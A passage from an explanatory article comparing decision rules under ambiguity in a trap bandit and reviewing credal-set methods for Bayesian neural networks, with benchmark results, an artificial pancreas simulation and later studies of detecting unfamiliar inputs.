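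The other rules lead to different choices in the trap bandit. Once the agent knows which arm pays more, that arm is worth 0.7 in a safe world and −9.3 in a risky one, while the other arm is worth 0.3 in both. Under Hurwicz's rule, the agent pulls the better-paying arm if its weight on the best case is above 0.96. A Bayesian would need a prior above 0.96 on the safe world to do the same. With only two possible worlds, the weight is equivalent to a prior, so a designer who would have got the prior wrong can get the weight wrong too.

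Smooth ambiguity explicitly requires a prior, but that prior can understate the risk by more. With the same φ as in the table, the agent avoids the better-paying arm if its prior on the risky world is above about 0.7%, instead of 4%. This would have protected the designer whose 1% prior caused a 65% catastrophe rate, but not one whose prior was 0.5%. No φ would protect a designer who gave the risky world zero probability.

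Engineers can use different rules for different decisions. The worst case suits a limit on harm, where the specification is supposed to hold whichever world is real. But it is a poor way to choose among actions that already meet that limit, as Exp3's result against the maximin agent suggests. A controller could use the upper probability of harm to decide which actions are allowed, then use an ordinary expectation or an agnostic learner to choose among them.

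### Credal sets in neural networks

The agents so far had a handful of hypotheses, but *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. Engineers choose several priors over the weights and, if they wish, several network designs, and train one network for each combination. They keep the networks' forecasts separate instead of averaging them. The forecasts are the corners of a credal set, and strong disagreement among them is a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The method's 95% prediction range is the union of all the networks' 95% ranges, so every distribution in the set gives it a probability of at least 95%.

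One test used images corrupted by noise and let each method decline the cases it was least certain about. The scores are accuracies averaged over different rates of declining:

| Images | Single network | Averaged ensemble | Credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 0.732 | 0.882 | 0.881 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.597 | 0.762 | 0.788 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.433 | 0.531 | 0.560 |
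| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.627 | 0.697 | 0.695 |

Most of the improvement comes from having several networks, and keeping their forecasts apart adds between nothing and 0.03. The credal set did better at recognising images from a different collection than the one it was trained on. With its measure of missing knowledge, it beat the ensemble's equivalent in all 12 pairings of collections. After training on digits, for example, it gave a house number a higher uncertainty than a digit 97% of the time, against 81% for the ensemble. But a single network also produces two measures of uncertainty, and the better of them beat the credal set in five of the 12 pairings. (Engineers wouldn't know in advance which of the two to use.)

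Caprio and colleagues also used the forecasts to control a simulated artificial pancreas, which chose insulin doses from predicted ranges of blood glucose. The networks had learned from records without meals, but the simulated patients ate, so the model was misspecified. Compared with the averaged ensemble, the credal set reduced the time spent at dangerous glucose levels by 5.5% with 95% ranges and 0.6% with 99% ranges, but increased it by 5.8% with 90% ranges. When the networks differed in design instead of in their random starting points, the reductions were 0.9% and 0.3%, and the increase was 6.6%.

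These effects are small and inconsistent, even though the method's ranges are always at least as cautious. One likely reason is that too little insulin lets glucose climb and too much can put the patient in a coma, so a wider range signals both dangers without indicating whether the controller should give more or less.

Caprio and colleagues argue for robustness by proving that a credal set is never further from the truth than any one of its members. They note that this follows from defining the set's distance as that of its closest member. The result also holds for a set padded with absurd members, which would make a guardrail block many useful actions.

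Later work has mostly improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Credal deep ensembles train each network to give a range of probabilities for every class. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), these ensembles recognise unfamiliar inputs better than standard ensembles and perform about as well on familiar ones. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that their stated confidence also matches their accuracy more closely. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, make similar claims for a wider family of methods on CIFAR-10, though they are arguing for an approach they helped develop.

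A broader comparison on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, gives less reason to credit the sets themselves. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that a single network was hard to beat when methods could decline uncertain cases. The methods that did beat it included both credal methods and methods that average over distributions, which suggested to them that the underlying ensemble matters more than how the uncertainty is represented. On images very unlike the training data, a credal method and an ordinary deep ensemble both clearly outperformed the single network. For credal Bayesian deep learning, they found only an empty code repository, so they wrote their own version with ten priors.

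Their single ImageNet network took about three hours to train, and their ensemble took about 25. Turning an existing ensemble's forecasts into a credal set needs no further training, but *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) points out that retraining a very large model even once is rarely feasible. Hofman and colleagues include a method that needs less computation because it builds ranges around the forecasts of one trained model.

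Adding networks also doesn't necessarily add the missing hypothesis. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes that a credal set built from an ordinary ensemble gets its width only from the networks' random starting points. Ten pancreas models with different starting points, all trained on records without meals, may disagree about many things, but none of them has learned how a patient responds to eating.
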